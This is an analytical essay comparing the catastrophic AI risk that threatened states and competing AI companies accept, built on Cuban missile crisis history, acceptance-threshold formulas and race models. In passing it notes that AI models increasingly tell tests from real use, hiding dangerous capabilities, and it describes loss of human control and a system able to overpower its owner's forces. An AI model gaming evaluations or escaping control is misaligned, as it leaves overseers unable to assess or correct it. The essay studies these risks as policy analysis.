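# Catastrophic risk accepted by states facing military threat and by AI companies competing for the market

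## What it means to accept a catastrophic risk

Leaders of states and companies sometimes go ahead with something they believe could end in catastrophe. In AI governance, the study of how governments and companies steer the development of artificial intelligence, people disagree about whether a government that fears military defeat or a company that fears losing its market is more willing to build and use unsafe AI. In this comparison, a catastrophe is an outcome on the scale of nuclear war, human extinction or the permanent loss of human control. People who give numerical estimates of the risk often mean something narrower or vaguer, so each estimate needs to be accompanied by its own definition.

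The best-known military case is the Cuban missile crisis. In October 1962, American spy planes photographed launch sites that the Soviet Union was building in Cuba for nuclear missiles that could reach Washington. President John F. Kennedy and his advisers spent a week weighing an air strike, an invasion and a naval blockade (Dixit, McAdams and Skeath, 2023, *We haven't got but one more day*). He chose the blockade and announced it on television on 22 October. In the speech, he acknowledged the danger, saying the United States would not "prematurely or unnecessarily" risk worldwide nuclear war, but neither would it "shrink from that risk at any time it must be faced" (Sherwin, 2012, *One Step from Nuclear War*). Kennedy put the odds of war at between one in three and even, according to Hellman (2012) in *Optional Reading on Risk Analysis and The Cuban Missile Crisis*.

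In September 2025 an interviewer asked Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for his p(doom), an informal term for a person's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe. Amodei said he hated the term, then gave a 25% chance that things go "really, really badly", according to Axios' *Amodei on AI* (2025). Anthropic continued to develop some of the most capable AI systems, and a year later it was weeks away from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

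Kennedy and Amodei each named a large risk and went ahead, but their situations differed. Kennedy's danger fell mostly within two weeks, while Amodei's has no date. Kennedy was also practising brinkmanship, which means deliberately raising a shared risk of war so that the other side gives way first. Dixit and colleagues call it "a deliberate and controlled loss of control". Kennedy used the danger as leverage, whereas for an AI company it is a by-product of what the company wants to sell. We therefore learn very little from comparing Amodei's 25% with Kennedy's one in three until we know what each man thought would happen if he held back.

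### Frontier, misaligned and unsafe AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general AI systems of the day. The boundary moves as the technology improves, which is why *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the term by capability and sets no fixed threshold for a model's size or the computing power that went into training it. (Its definition also takes in the most capable specialised models, and the agents and robots that developers build on top of them.)

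Developers train these systems on data rather than programming them rule by rule, and a trained system can have aims that its developers did not intend. Such a system is called misaligned. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, defines misalignment somewhat more broadly, as a propensity to use capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions, values or norms. The worst case it describes is loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and nobody has a clear path to regaining it.

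Unsafe AI is a different idea. A system is unsafe if someone builds or uses it before there is good evidence that it does what its makers intend and that people can stop it. It might later behave well, but it was still unsafe when its makers switched it on, just as a bridge is unsafe if nobody has checked whether it can carry the traffic. AI developers call the document meant to supply this evidence a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe in a particular setting. A good safety case is hard to write. Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. A developer who wants the evidence may be unable to get it in time, and then has to choose between waiting and going ahead without it.

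### Risks that leaders accept, deny or miss

A leader knowingly accepts a risk when they believe at the time that it exists and run it anyway. Kennedy did this with the risk of war. Douglas Dillon, his Treasury secretary, attended the same meetings and came to think that an invasion of Cuba might be necessary. In remarks at a 1987 conference, quoted by Hellman, he recalled that "we didn't think there was any real risk of a nuclear exchange". Because Dillon, by his own account, saw almost no nuclear risk, his support for military action doesn't show how much he would have tolerated.

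Four Soviet submarines near the blockade line each carried a nuclear torpedo, Sherwin writes, and on 27 October the commander of one of them, convinced that he was under attack, loaded his and came within seconds of launching it. The United States did not learn of this until almost 40 years later. The torpedoes made the blockade more dangerous than it looked, but they were not part of the risk that Kennedy accepted, except to the extent that his estimate of the odds allowed for dangers he did not know about.

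The same distinction applies to AI. A chief executive who believes there is a 25% chance of disaster and builds the system anyway has accepted a risk, while one who builds the same system but thinks the worry is science fiction has made a judgement about the facts. The two companies might look equally reckless from outside, but better evidence of danger could stop the second executive, whereas the first already believes in the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some reason to think that people do knowingly accept risks in a race. In the experiment, people played a simplified race game, very different from a decision about human survival, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. The paper concludes that players may take such risks because competition changes what the risk is worth to them, as well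 as because they underestimate it.

### Total risk and added risk

Total risk is the chance of catastrophe from all causes, including what rivals do. Added risk is the part of the total that exists only because a particular actor went ahead. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 25%, and would be 24% if one company shut down tomorrow, that company's chief executive can truthfully cite a 25% risk even though the company adds only one percentage point.

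Amodei's 25% referred to the future of AI as a whole, so it is a total and does not measure how much risk Anthropic adds. AI policy has a related term, marginal risk, which Bengio and colleagues define as how much releasing a model raises risk beyond what existing models or other technologies already pose. Estimating added risk requires a harder comparison, because it depends on what rivals would do if the actor were absent.

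Kennedy's odds also described the total risk, though far more of that risk depended on him. Leaving the missiles in place still carried some danger. He told his advisers that the Soviets might use them to force the Western powers out of West Berlin, and a confrontation there could also have led to war.

### The acceptance threshold

How much risk a leader will run depends on what the leader expects to get for it. Let V_R be the expected value of racing if no catastrophe occurs, V_H the expected value of holding back if no catastrophe occurs, and C the value of the catastrophe. (An expected value is the average of the possible results, weighted by their chances.) Let p be the chance that racing leads to catastrophe, and suppose for now that holding back carries no such risk. Racing then looks better as long as

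(1 − p) × V_R + p × C > V_H

which rearranges to

p < (V_R − V_H) / (V_R − C).

The right-hand side is the acceptance threshold, the highest chance of catastrophe at which racing still looks better to the decision-maker than holding back. The numerator is what the decision-maker gains if racing goes well, and the denominator is what it loses if racing goes badly.

Nuclear strategists used such thresholds long before anyone applied them to AI. Powell (2003), in *Nuclear Deterrence Theory, Nuclear Proliferation, and National Missile Defense*, defines a state's "resolve" as the greatest risk of a nuclear strike it will run to prevail. His formula is (w + s) / (w + d), where w is the payoff from winning, s the loss from giving in and d the loss from disaster. This is the expression above with V_R = w, V_H = −s and C = −d. In Powell's model, a state that runs the risk and survives is sure to win,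 whereas an AI developer can do the same and still lose the race.

In a hypothetical example of how the threshold works, the leader values victory at 100 and catastrophe at 0, and has a 60% chance of winning by racing and a 30% chance by holding back.

Suppose first that defeat is worth 0, as bad as the catastrophe. Racing is worth 60 if nothing goes wrong and holding back is worth 30, so the threshold is 30/60, meaning this leader would race if the risk of ending the world were below 50%.

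If defeat is instead unpleasant but tolerable, worth 80, then racing is worth 0.6 × 100 + 0.4 × 80 = 92, holding back is worth 0.3 × 100 + 0.7 × 80 = 86, and the threshold drops to 6/92, about 6.5%. Only the value of defeat has changed; the contest and the catastrophe are the same as before. Even if racing raised the chance of winning to 90%, the threshold would reach only about 12%. Much of the argument about states and companies is therefore about how bad defeat would be for each.

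*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, a 2025 study of how safeguards in computer chips could support agreements between states, models defeat and catastrophe as equally bad. It acknowledges that this is probably unrealistic, since states would likely prefer conquest by humans to destruction by AIs. If defeat is less bad than catastrophe, it is easier for a state to hold back alone, as in the example. But the study notes that a milder defeat could also make a state somewhat more tempted to break an agreement to hold back together, because losing the race that followed would be less bad.

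A catastrophe can also be far worse than defeat, in which case C is below zero. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) reverses the calculation by fixing the chance of catastrophe from racing at 15% and working out how bad the catastrophe must be before a state prefers to pause. In the example with defeat at 0, C would have to fall to −140, which makes the catastrophe worse than defeat by 1.4 times the distance between defeat and victory. Someone who thinks human extinction is incomparably worse than losing a war would put C much lower, and would have a threshold close to zero.

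In the third case, holding back is no longer safe. Defeat is still worth 80, but rivals create a 20% risk of catastrophe whatever this leader does. Holding back is therefore worth 0.8 × 86 = 68.8. Racing is worth 92 × (1 − p), where p is the total risk of catastrophe. This stays above 68.8 until p reaches about 25%, so the leader accepts up to about 5 percentage points more risk than they would face by holding back.

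| Value of defeat | Risk from rivals alone | V_R | V_H | Highest total risk the leader accepts | Added part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 60 | 30 | 50% | 50 points |
| 80 | 0% | 92 | 86 | about 6.5% | about 6.5 points |
| 80 | 20% | 92 | 86 | about 25% | about 5 points |

The leader who refuses anything above 6.5% when holding back is safe and the leader who goes ahead at 25% have identical preferences. They differ only in what they believe about their rivals. (That the last total matches Amodei's figure is an accident of the numbers and no evidence of how he reasons.)

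*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this reasoning to its extreme. If ruin is equally likely whether a player leads or follows, the harm from ruin appears on both sides of the comparison and cancels out, so no catastrophe, however large, deters anyone from deploying. The algebra is right, but the conclusion depends heavily on the two probabilities being equal. If going ahead raises the chance of ruin by even a few percentage points, the harm no longer cancels out. The belief that "someone else will build it anyway" may also be false, or may be true only because rivals believe it too. If five companies each add five percentage points of risk, each can treat the other twenty as unavoidable.

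The threshold is a maximum, and leaders usually take much less risk than it allows. In one of Powell's examples, a state with a resolve of 10% runs a risk of only about 1.5%, because pushing harder does not guarantee that the other side will back down. Kennedy's conduct fits this, as Dixit and colleagues write that in the second week of the crisis he seemed constantly to favour the lowest-key options. So a leader who runs a small risk may have been willing to run a much larger one.

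### What the formula leaves out

The formula uses the decision-maker's own values, but everyone bears the harm. Roussel and colleagues treat uncontrolled AI as a public harm because it threatens the developer and the rival alike. It also threatens billions of people who belong to neither side and would gain little from either's victory. A leader who counts only his own side's losses will set C too high and accept more risk than those people would. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) addresses this by including the hazard a racer imposes on others as a separate part of the hurdle that racing must clear. The acceptance threshold has no such term. It describes what a leader would choose, and someone else must judge whether that choice is defensible.

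The probability p is itself uncertain. McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, had much the same information as the president and thought the odds of war were on the order of 1%. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, found that when the odds are highly ambiguous, many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their own best estimates. This tendency makes leaders careful if the catastrophe is the worst outcome they have in mind, but a leader preoccupied with defeat could apply the same pessimism to a rival's progress and speed up.

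Finally, leaders may not calculate the risk at all. Ellsberg's *The Crude Analysis of Strategic Choices* (1960) defines a "critical risk", the probability of an enemy attack at which a leader becomes indifferent between waiting and striking first. But he described the framework as at most "a machine for asking useful questions", and warned that a government's behaviour might be impulsive, badly coordinated or the work of subordinates acting without orders. *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (Pauly and McDermott, 2023) draws on research into emotion in crises and traces the risk in brinkmanship to accidents, leaders' self-control and their control of others. On 27 October 1962 a Soviet commander in Cuba shot down an American spy plane and killed its pilot. According to Sherwin, the commander had decided on his own, though Kennedy's advisers all assumed that the order had come from Moscow.

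## The case that states fearing defeat accept more risk

Some people expect states to accept more risk with AI than companies would, because defeat by a foreign power can end a government and sometimes the nation it governs. The worse defeat looks to a leader, the higher the risk of catastrophe that leader will accept.

A company that loses its market has more protection than a state that is defeated. Courts enforce the company's contracts and divide its remaining assets if it goes bankrupt, and its staff can look for other jobs. No court or police force above states does the same for a defeated country. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, also note that regulation can sometimes stop competitors from cutting corners, but that this is difficult beyond the borders of a sovereign state.

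Realist scholars of international relations infer that states must put their own survival first. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) use a version of this theory in which being at an adversary's total mercy is a worst case equal to human extinction. They apply it to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at almost all mental tasks. In *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy*, the blogger thezvi calls superintelligence's imminent development "an existential threat to the power of everyone not developing it".

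Countries can recover from ordinary defeats, as France did when it was freed four years after Germany conquered it in 1940. A decisive advantage, a lead so large that rivals can no longer resist or catch up, would prevent such a recovery. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argues in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would produce a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares a lead of one to three years with the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in 1991. Weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's helped the coalition win the ground war in 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead, and Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000.

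Aschenbrenner expects the advantage to hold even against nuclear weapons. Better sensors could find submarines, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage missiles, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every missile the other side fired. A dictator whose robot soldiers and police always obeyed would not have to fear a coup or uprising, so the losers might never get another chance. The forum post *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes an advocate of racing who points out that the loser could not build its own system in retaliation after the winner struck, and who concludes that "there is no pause button".

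### "Better dead than Red"

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an AI race could lead officials to "tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. They compare this thinking to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", which implied that losing to an adversary was worse than risking nuclear war. If several powers accepted such a risk, they write, the result would be "global Russian roulette". For example, if three powers each ran an independent 10% risk, the chance that at least one of them lost control would be about 27%.

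Officials can accept a double-digit risk of catastrophe without believing that defeat is worse than death, which is the slogan's literal meaning. The hypothetical leader described earlier values victory at 100 and catastrophe at 0, and racing raises this leader's chance of winning from 30% to 60%. If the leader values defeat at about 71, racing is worthwhile at any risk up to 10%, even though the loss from defeat is less than a third of the loss from catastrophe. If the leader instead believed the slogan literally and valued defeat at −20, the limit would be about 69%.

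The passage is a prediction by analogy, and at least one person close to an earlier decision of this kind reasoned the other way. Arthur Compton, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, considered the possibility that the first test would vaporise the earth's atmosphere. In a 1959 article that Katzke and Futerman quote, he said it was better to accept "the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Hendrycks and colleagues give his limit as three chances in a million, which is more than 30,000 times lower than 10%. Compton was a scientist, not a head of state, and he was recalling his view long after Germany had lost the war. But he was comparing extinction with defeat by an enemy as frightening as Nazi Germany, and he still considered extinction far worse.

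Rendall and colleagues quote the slogan passage to support a warning that fear of a rival's decisive advantage could drive otherwise responsible actors to cut corners. They add that a state might risk nuclear war to stop a rival from gaining it, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis. They think this especially likely if the rival's systems were clearly in an intelligence explosion, a feedback loop in which AI builds better AI at increasing speed. But they also say that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, that an attack might not stop the rival's programme, and that it is hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over activity that looks harmless.

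A state that threatened war to stop a rival's AI project would accept a risk of catastrophe, but would do so to prevent AI from being built. Hendrycks and colleagues propose to turn such threats into a system of deterrence. As *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) describes it, no state would build superintelligence because it would expect rivals to derail the project by sabotage, cyberattack or, as a last resort, missiles. Fear of defeat would then slow AI development. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum could not determine whether this system or an open race would carry the higher risk of nuclear escalation. Either way, we cannot infer from a government's tolerance for nuclear risk how much unsafe AI it would build.

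### A lead as a way to buy safety

Aschenbrenner also argues that a national lead makes AI safer. A country two years ahead could use part of its lead for safety, perhaps by pausing for six months during the intelligence explosion or by moving much of its computing power to research on controlling the new systems. He thinks that with a lead of only two months, the United States would have no time to spare and would almost certainly race on without restraint.

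He has little faith in a treaty. Governments that understood AI well enough to fear it would also see how much they could gain by breaking the agreement, and each would fear that others were about to break it. He prefers the approach the United States took with nuclear weapons. It offered other countries help with peaceful nuclear technology in exchange for not building bombs, and backed the arrangement with its military power.

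If Aschenbrenner is right, a government that races to build up a lead is trying to lower the total risk and may believe it is adding none, so its racing would not show an unusual tolerance for catastrophe. His account of the two-month lead is better evidence that threatened states accept more risk, because in that case the government knows the danger and goes ahead anyway.

The plan works only if the government spends its lead on safety. A leader who fears defeat has a reason not to, because every month spent on safety lets the rival come closer. Rendall and colleagues observe that the Trump administration has said it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be aligned. They add that Aschenbrenner seems to assume that China would not start a preventive war while the United States pulled ahead, and that the United States could then intimidate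 or disarm China without unacceptable losses.

Racing may also fail to produce the lead. Aschenbrenner himself warns that China could steal American algorithms or trained models unless AI companies improve their security. *Against Aschenbrenner* objects that presenting AI as a matter of national security helps create the dangerous world he describes. If China speeds up because American officials say they are racing, both countries end up in the close race that Aschenbrenner considers most dangerous.

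### Whether the race defeats itself

Katzke and Futerman grant the two assumptions behind the case for racing: that the first superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that states know this and put their survival first. They argue that, if both are true, racing endangers even the state that wins.

If an American project threatened to make China's nuclear deterrent useless, China would have reason to attack the project's data centres and chip factories before the system was built. The United States could avoid this only if China did not understand what superintelligence means, did not know about the project, or expected to win the race itself. In the first case, there would be no race to win. The second would be hard to achieve because the project would need enormous data centres and a great many people. The third would require a race so close that nobody had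 time for safety. Espionage makes an attack less necessary only by letting China keep up, which removes the lead that the United States was racing for.

Keeping control of the system would also be harder. If progress were gradual, rivals would have time to copy it or interfere, so a decisive advantage probably requires a sudden leap in capability, which is when methods of control are most likely to fail. A system that could defeat every foreign army could probably defeat its owner's army too. Even if the system stayed under control, the few people who ran it would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens, so an American victory could end the democracy that the project was meant to defend.

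These are good reasons not to race, but they do not show that frightened leaders will refrain. The argument about war even supports the claim that states accept large risks, since it implies that a state facing defeat would attack a nuclear power. Katzke and Futerman also give an example of a state that races knowing the risk. In it, the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% chance of losing control in a way that threatens human survival. It also believes that if it refrains, there is a 20% chance that China will build the system and either gain a decisive advantage or cause humans to lose control. The United States regards a decisive Chinese advantage as equally bad as a loss of control, so it builds.

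The example depends heavily on treating Chinese dominance as no better than extinction. Suppose that success and a world in which nobody builds are each worth 100 to the United States, that extinction is worth 0, and that China would keep control of its system. Building is then worth 90. If Chinese dominance is also worth 0, holding back is worth 80 and the United States builds, as in the example. If Chinese dominance is worth 50, the two choices are equal, and if it is worth 80, holding back is better, at 96. Under these assumptions, the United States would accept a 10% risk of extinction only if it considered defeat at least half as bad as extinction.

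### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing, whatever the other does, even though both are better off if neither races than if both do. If AI competition has this structure, reassurance is useless, because a state will race even when it is sure its rival will hold back. In a stag hunt, also called a trust dilemma, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race.

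Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum begin with payoffs that make the race a prisoner's dilemma and revise them in three steps. The numbers are illustrative, and only their order matters. Each column includes the changes from the columns before it.

| Outcome for one state | Case for racing | Racing is more dangerous | Decisive advantage is doubtful | Cooperation brings gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 | 5 |
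| Only this state races | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the rival races | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Making a two-sided race more dangerous does not change the game's structure, because a state still gains by racing alone. The dilemma disappears only when the decisive advantage looks doubtful. The last step turns the game into a stag hunt. Someone certain that superintelligence would bring world dominance could therefore accept the second column and reject the rest.

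*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* reaches a stag hunt by a route that does not depend on doubting the prize. Let the value of a world in which nobody builds be 0, let W be the value of winning and D the (negative) value of catastrophe, and let p be the chance that the winner's AI causes one. Racing against a rival who holds back is then worth

(1 − p) × W + p × D,

which is negative whenever

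p > W / (W − D).

If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, a state that trusts its rival should hold back at any risk above 10%. If it is 99 times as bad, the threshold falls to 1%.

The value of losing doesn't appear in this formula, so fear of defeat, however great, gives a state no reason to race against a rival it knows will hold back. This is a serious problem for the claim that fear of defeat makes a race inevitable.

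Fear of defeat matters again as soon as the state is unsure whether its rival will hold back. The forum post assumes that the rivals are equally likely to win if both race, and that everyone's fate depends on whether the winner's AI is safe. Under these assumptions, with a 20% risk of a catastrophe nine times as bad as winning is good, a state should hold back when it thinks its rival is more than about 29% likely to do the same, if losing is no worse than a world in which nobody builds. The threshold rises to about 44% if losing is as bad as winning is good. If losing is as bad as the catastrophe, the threshold is 80%, and governments are seldom that sure of an enemy.

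Katzke and Futerman are more hopeful. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back, 2 if it races alone, 1 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. A state should therefore hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will too. Even very imperfect inspections could then sustain an agreement. They expect the largest data centres to be easy to observe, but acknowledge that better algorithms could make smaller and less visible projects possible. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on whether a state should race if it is certain that its rival will race regardless, because they consider such certainty unrealistic.

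Other models produce both kinds of game, depending on their assumptions. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a single prisoner's dilemma between the United States and China, and finds that they sabotage each other even though cooperation would bring the most economic growth. Adding powerful new weapons or the option of a pre-emptive strike makes the competition worse, while adding dangers such as misaligned AI could make cooperation possible. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a race is the only stable outcome when the two states are nearly level and each fears the other's first-mover advantage more than it fears catastrophe. When the gap is wider, the leader may pause while the state behind keeps racing in the hope of overtaking it. So the state closer to defeat may take the risk even if its rival behaves responsibly.

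### The facts the view depends on

The view holds only if leaders believe that AI could give a rival a lasting decisive advantage, which many specialists doubt. According to Rendall and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon argues in an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that dominance might require a very large lead, which rivals could prevent by stealing models or sabotaging data centres. Even a mistaken fear can make leaders reckless, but if they come to share these doubts, defeat will look more survivable and they will accept less risk. Governments could also act to make defeat more survivable. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*,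 Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend that the United States prioritise avoiding strategic disaster and develop ways to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever course the technology takes.

Leaders would also have to believe in the danger of losing control. Rendall and colleagues warn that policymakers who dismiss superintelligence as science fiction may underestimate that danger.

The argument applies only if the rival is racing, or at least seems likely to. Rendall and colleagues find no clear sign that China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also note that Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China, which is odd for a government that fears defeat. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concluded that the story of a Chinese race for superintelligence is "almost entirely constructed and promoted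 by US-associated actors", and add that much of the lobbying comes from the technology industry.

Finally, the argument applies to AI only if governments decide how fast to build it. In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum saw relatively little government investment in advancing the most capable systems, and researchers still moved freely between leading companies and countries. A president's fear of defeat can produce unsafe AI only if the president directs the work, pays for it or removes rules that would slow the companies down.

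## The case that competing companies accept more risk

People who expect companies to accept more risk than states can point to companies' current behavior. Leaders of AI companies have said publicly that AI could cause a catastrophe, some putting the odds above 10%, and have kept building more capable systems. The claim that frightened states would gamble on unsafe AI, by contrast, is mostly a prediction, because no government has yet faced defeat by superintelligence.

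AI companies have also accepted catastrophic risk in peacetime, without a threat like the one Kennedy faced in Cuba. *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026) recounts how Anthropic's founders quit OpenAI in 2021 to start a competitor that they presented as more safety-minded. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) quotes a 2023 statement, signed by the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories have had more than three years since then to reconsider accepting that risk.

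The gains from racing go largely to a company's owners and staff, while a catastrophe would harm everyone. The owners would suffer too, but as investors they cannot lose more than they put in. Suppose a company will be worth $1 trillion if it holds back and $2 trillion if it races, unless there is a catastrophe, which would leave it worth nothing. A company that looks only at its own value will race at any risk below 50%. If it also had to count $20 trillion of harm to other people, it would race only at risks below about 4.5%, and human extinction would be far worse than a $20 trillion loss. A government has more reason to count such harm because the victims would include its own citizens.

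### What Russell and Coxon argue

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, said in a February 2026 interview that he believed the head of each main AI company "wants to disarm" but that investors would fire any who stopped racing alone (Courthouse News, *AI 'arms race' risks human extinction, warns top computing expert*). He said some had stated this publicly and others had told him privately. He blamed governments for letting private companies "essentially play Russian roulette with every human being on earth". Whitworth (2025), in *We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks*, reports that an unnamed chief executive told Russell that no single company could pull out and that only a government could end the race.

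If Russell is right, a chief executive's own tolerance for risk matters less than the investors', because a cautious executive either goes along with them or is replaced by someone bolder. Competition may also favour risk-takers, since, as Rendall and colleagues point out, building advanced AI is faster and easier for those who disregard safety. But Russell's evidence is weaker than his argument, because it is largely what executives have told him, and they have an interest in saying that their investors would fire them.

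Jacob Coxon spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage when a model learns from vast quantities of data. On 8 September 2026 he resigned and wrote on X that the two companies were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, although Fortune (2026) observed that more senior people had said much the same at least four times since 2023. Coxon had little reason to make Anthropic's products seem powerful, which some sceptics think is why AI companies talk about extinction. He left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

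Coxon thought both companies' safety work was inadequate given the competitive pressure, though he did not accuse either of faking it, according to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026). Researchers could see the dangers but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also objected to private companies making such a decision on their own. In a post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he wrote that executives who sounded measured in the press expressed fear in private.

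Several people who stayed in the industry agreed with much of this. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend), replied that Coxon was correct about the danger and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Amodei wrote that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to *I Agree With Jacob* by the blogger paddo (2026). Two days before the resignation, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had called the idea of "racing forward at all costs" absurd given the stakes, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026).

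This is unusually direct evidence that people at AI companies knowingly accept a risk of catastrophe, but it is much less useful for judging whether a government in their place would accept more or less risk.

### Counting only part of the danger

A catastrophe would destroy the company that caused it, which should give even a selfish company a reason to slow down. Economists have built several models of why that reason may be too weak.

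In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (November 2026), the economist Li Gan models three companies during a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can do the work of machine-learning engineers and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to use to make its AI more capable. A company that uses more finishes sooner and is more likely to win a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any one company wipes out all three.

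Gan works out how much danger a month's delay must remove before a company will accept the delay. The answer is

r + (N − 1) × r + κ × (N − 1) × π,

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly discount rate (how much value a payoff loses by arriving a month later), κ is how strongly a head start improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

The first r is the ordinary loss from waiting. The middle term, which Gan calls the hazard externality, arises because a company that slows down makes its rivals safer too but bears the whole loss from the delay. The last term is the chance of winning that the company gives up to its rivals. With Gan's numbers, the terms are 0.25%, 0.5% and 7.5%, so a racing company refuses to wait a month unless the delay removes about 8.3% of hazard. If one rule bound all three companies, removing 0.25% would be enough,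 because no company loses its place in the race when all are delayed.

| | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| They choose separately, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| A common rule sets the pace | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

The common rule maximises the companies' combined profit and ignores harm to anyone else, so even three entirely selfish companies would take almost four times as long if they could bind one another to it.

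The 18 months and the 75% are assumptions that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also assumed that racing companies spend half their computing power on capability research, and then set the value of a head start at the level that would make that spending rational. The model can therefore be used to estimate how valuable a head start would have to be for companies to accept a 75% risk, and how much they would slow down under a common rule, but not to show that they will accept that risk.

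When Gan starts from a 25% risk instead of 75%, a common rule still cuts it to about 4%. How much of the gap is due to competition for the prize, and how much to the hazard externality, depends on which one Gan removes first. Averaged over both orders, competition for the prize accounts for 65% of the gap in the 75% case and 44% in the 25% case, and the hazard externality accounts for the rest.

The 75% is also a total risk, and each company adds much less than that. If one company alone slows to the common pace, its rivals cut their research share only from 50% to 35%, and the total falls to 57%. One company's decision to race therefore adds roughly 18 percentage points. Companies respond to lower danger by speeding up, which offsets part of the benefit of extra safety work. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every company devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk falls only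 to about 54%. For the same reason, Gan expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement that six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. It provides for safety audits but sets no limit on speed.

In Gan's model, a company that loses the race still ends up with a quarter of what the winner has. In the earlier examples about states, a leader's willingness to race depended heavily on how bad defeat would be. The companies in Gan's model race hard even though they could survive losing, because each controls only part of the danger.

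### Racing for a prize with negative value

Companies may race to build a technology even when they would all be better off if none of them built it. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) model firms that want to be first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed humans at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes into speed, and AGI is more likely to end in catastrophe when it arrives.

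In the model, a firm can expect to gain from achieving AGI only if the market is below a critical size. In larger markets, achieving AGI has a negative expected value, but firms race anyway. In an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Wioletta Dziuda explained that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins".

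A hypothetical example makes this easier to see. Five evenly matched companies could race for AGI. It is worth 100 to whoever builds it first, a catastrophe costs every company 100, and the chance of catastrophe is 60%. Even for the winner, AGI is worth

0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −20,

so a company with no rivals would leave it alone. But suppose four of the companies are already racing. If the fifth stays out, it expects to lose 60. If it joins, it has a one in five chance of the prize, and its expected result is

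0.2 × 0.4 × 100 − 0.6 × 100 = −52.

The company does better by joining the race, and would still do slightly better if its entry raised the risk of catastrophe from 60% to 66%. It accepts a very high total risk and a modest added risk, but would prefer that the race had never begun.

Competitive pressure helps explain why some executives build AI quickly while asking governments to regulate it. Ethan Bueno de Mesquita says that firms may support common rules because the rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety. An executive who does both could be consistent, and could even be acting out of self-interest.

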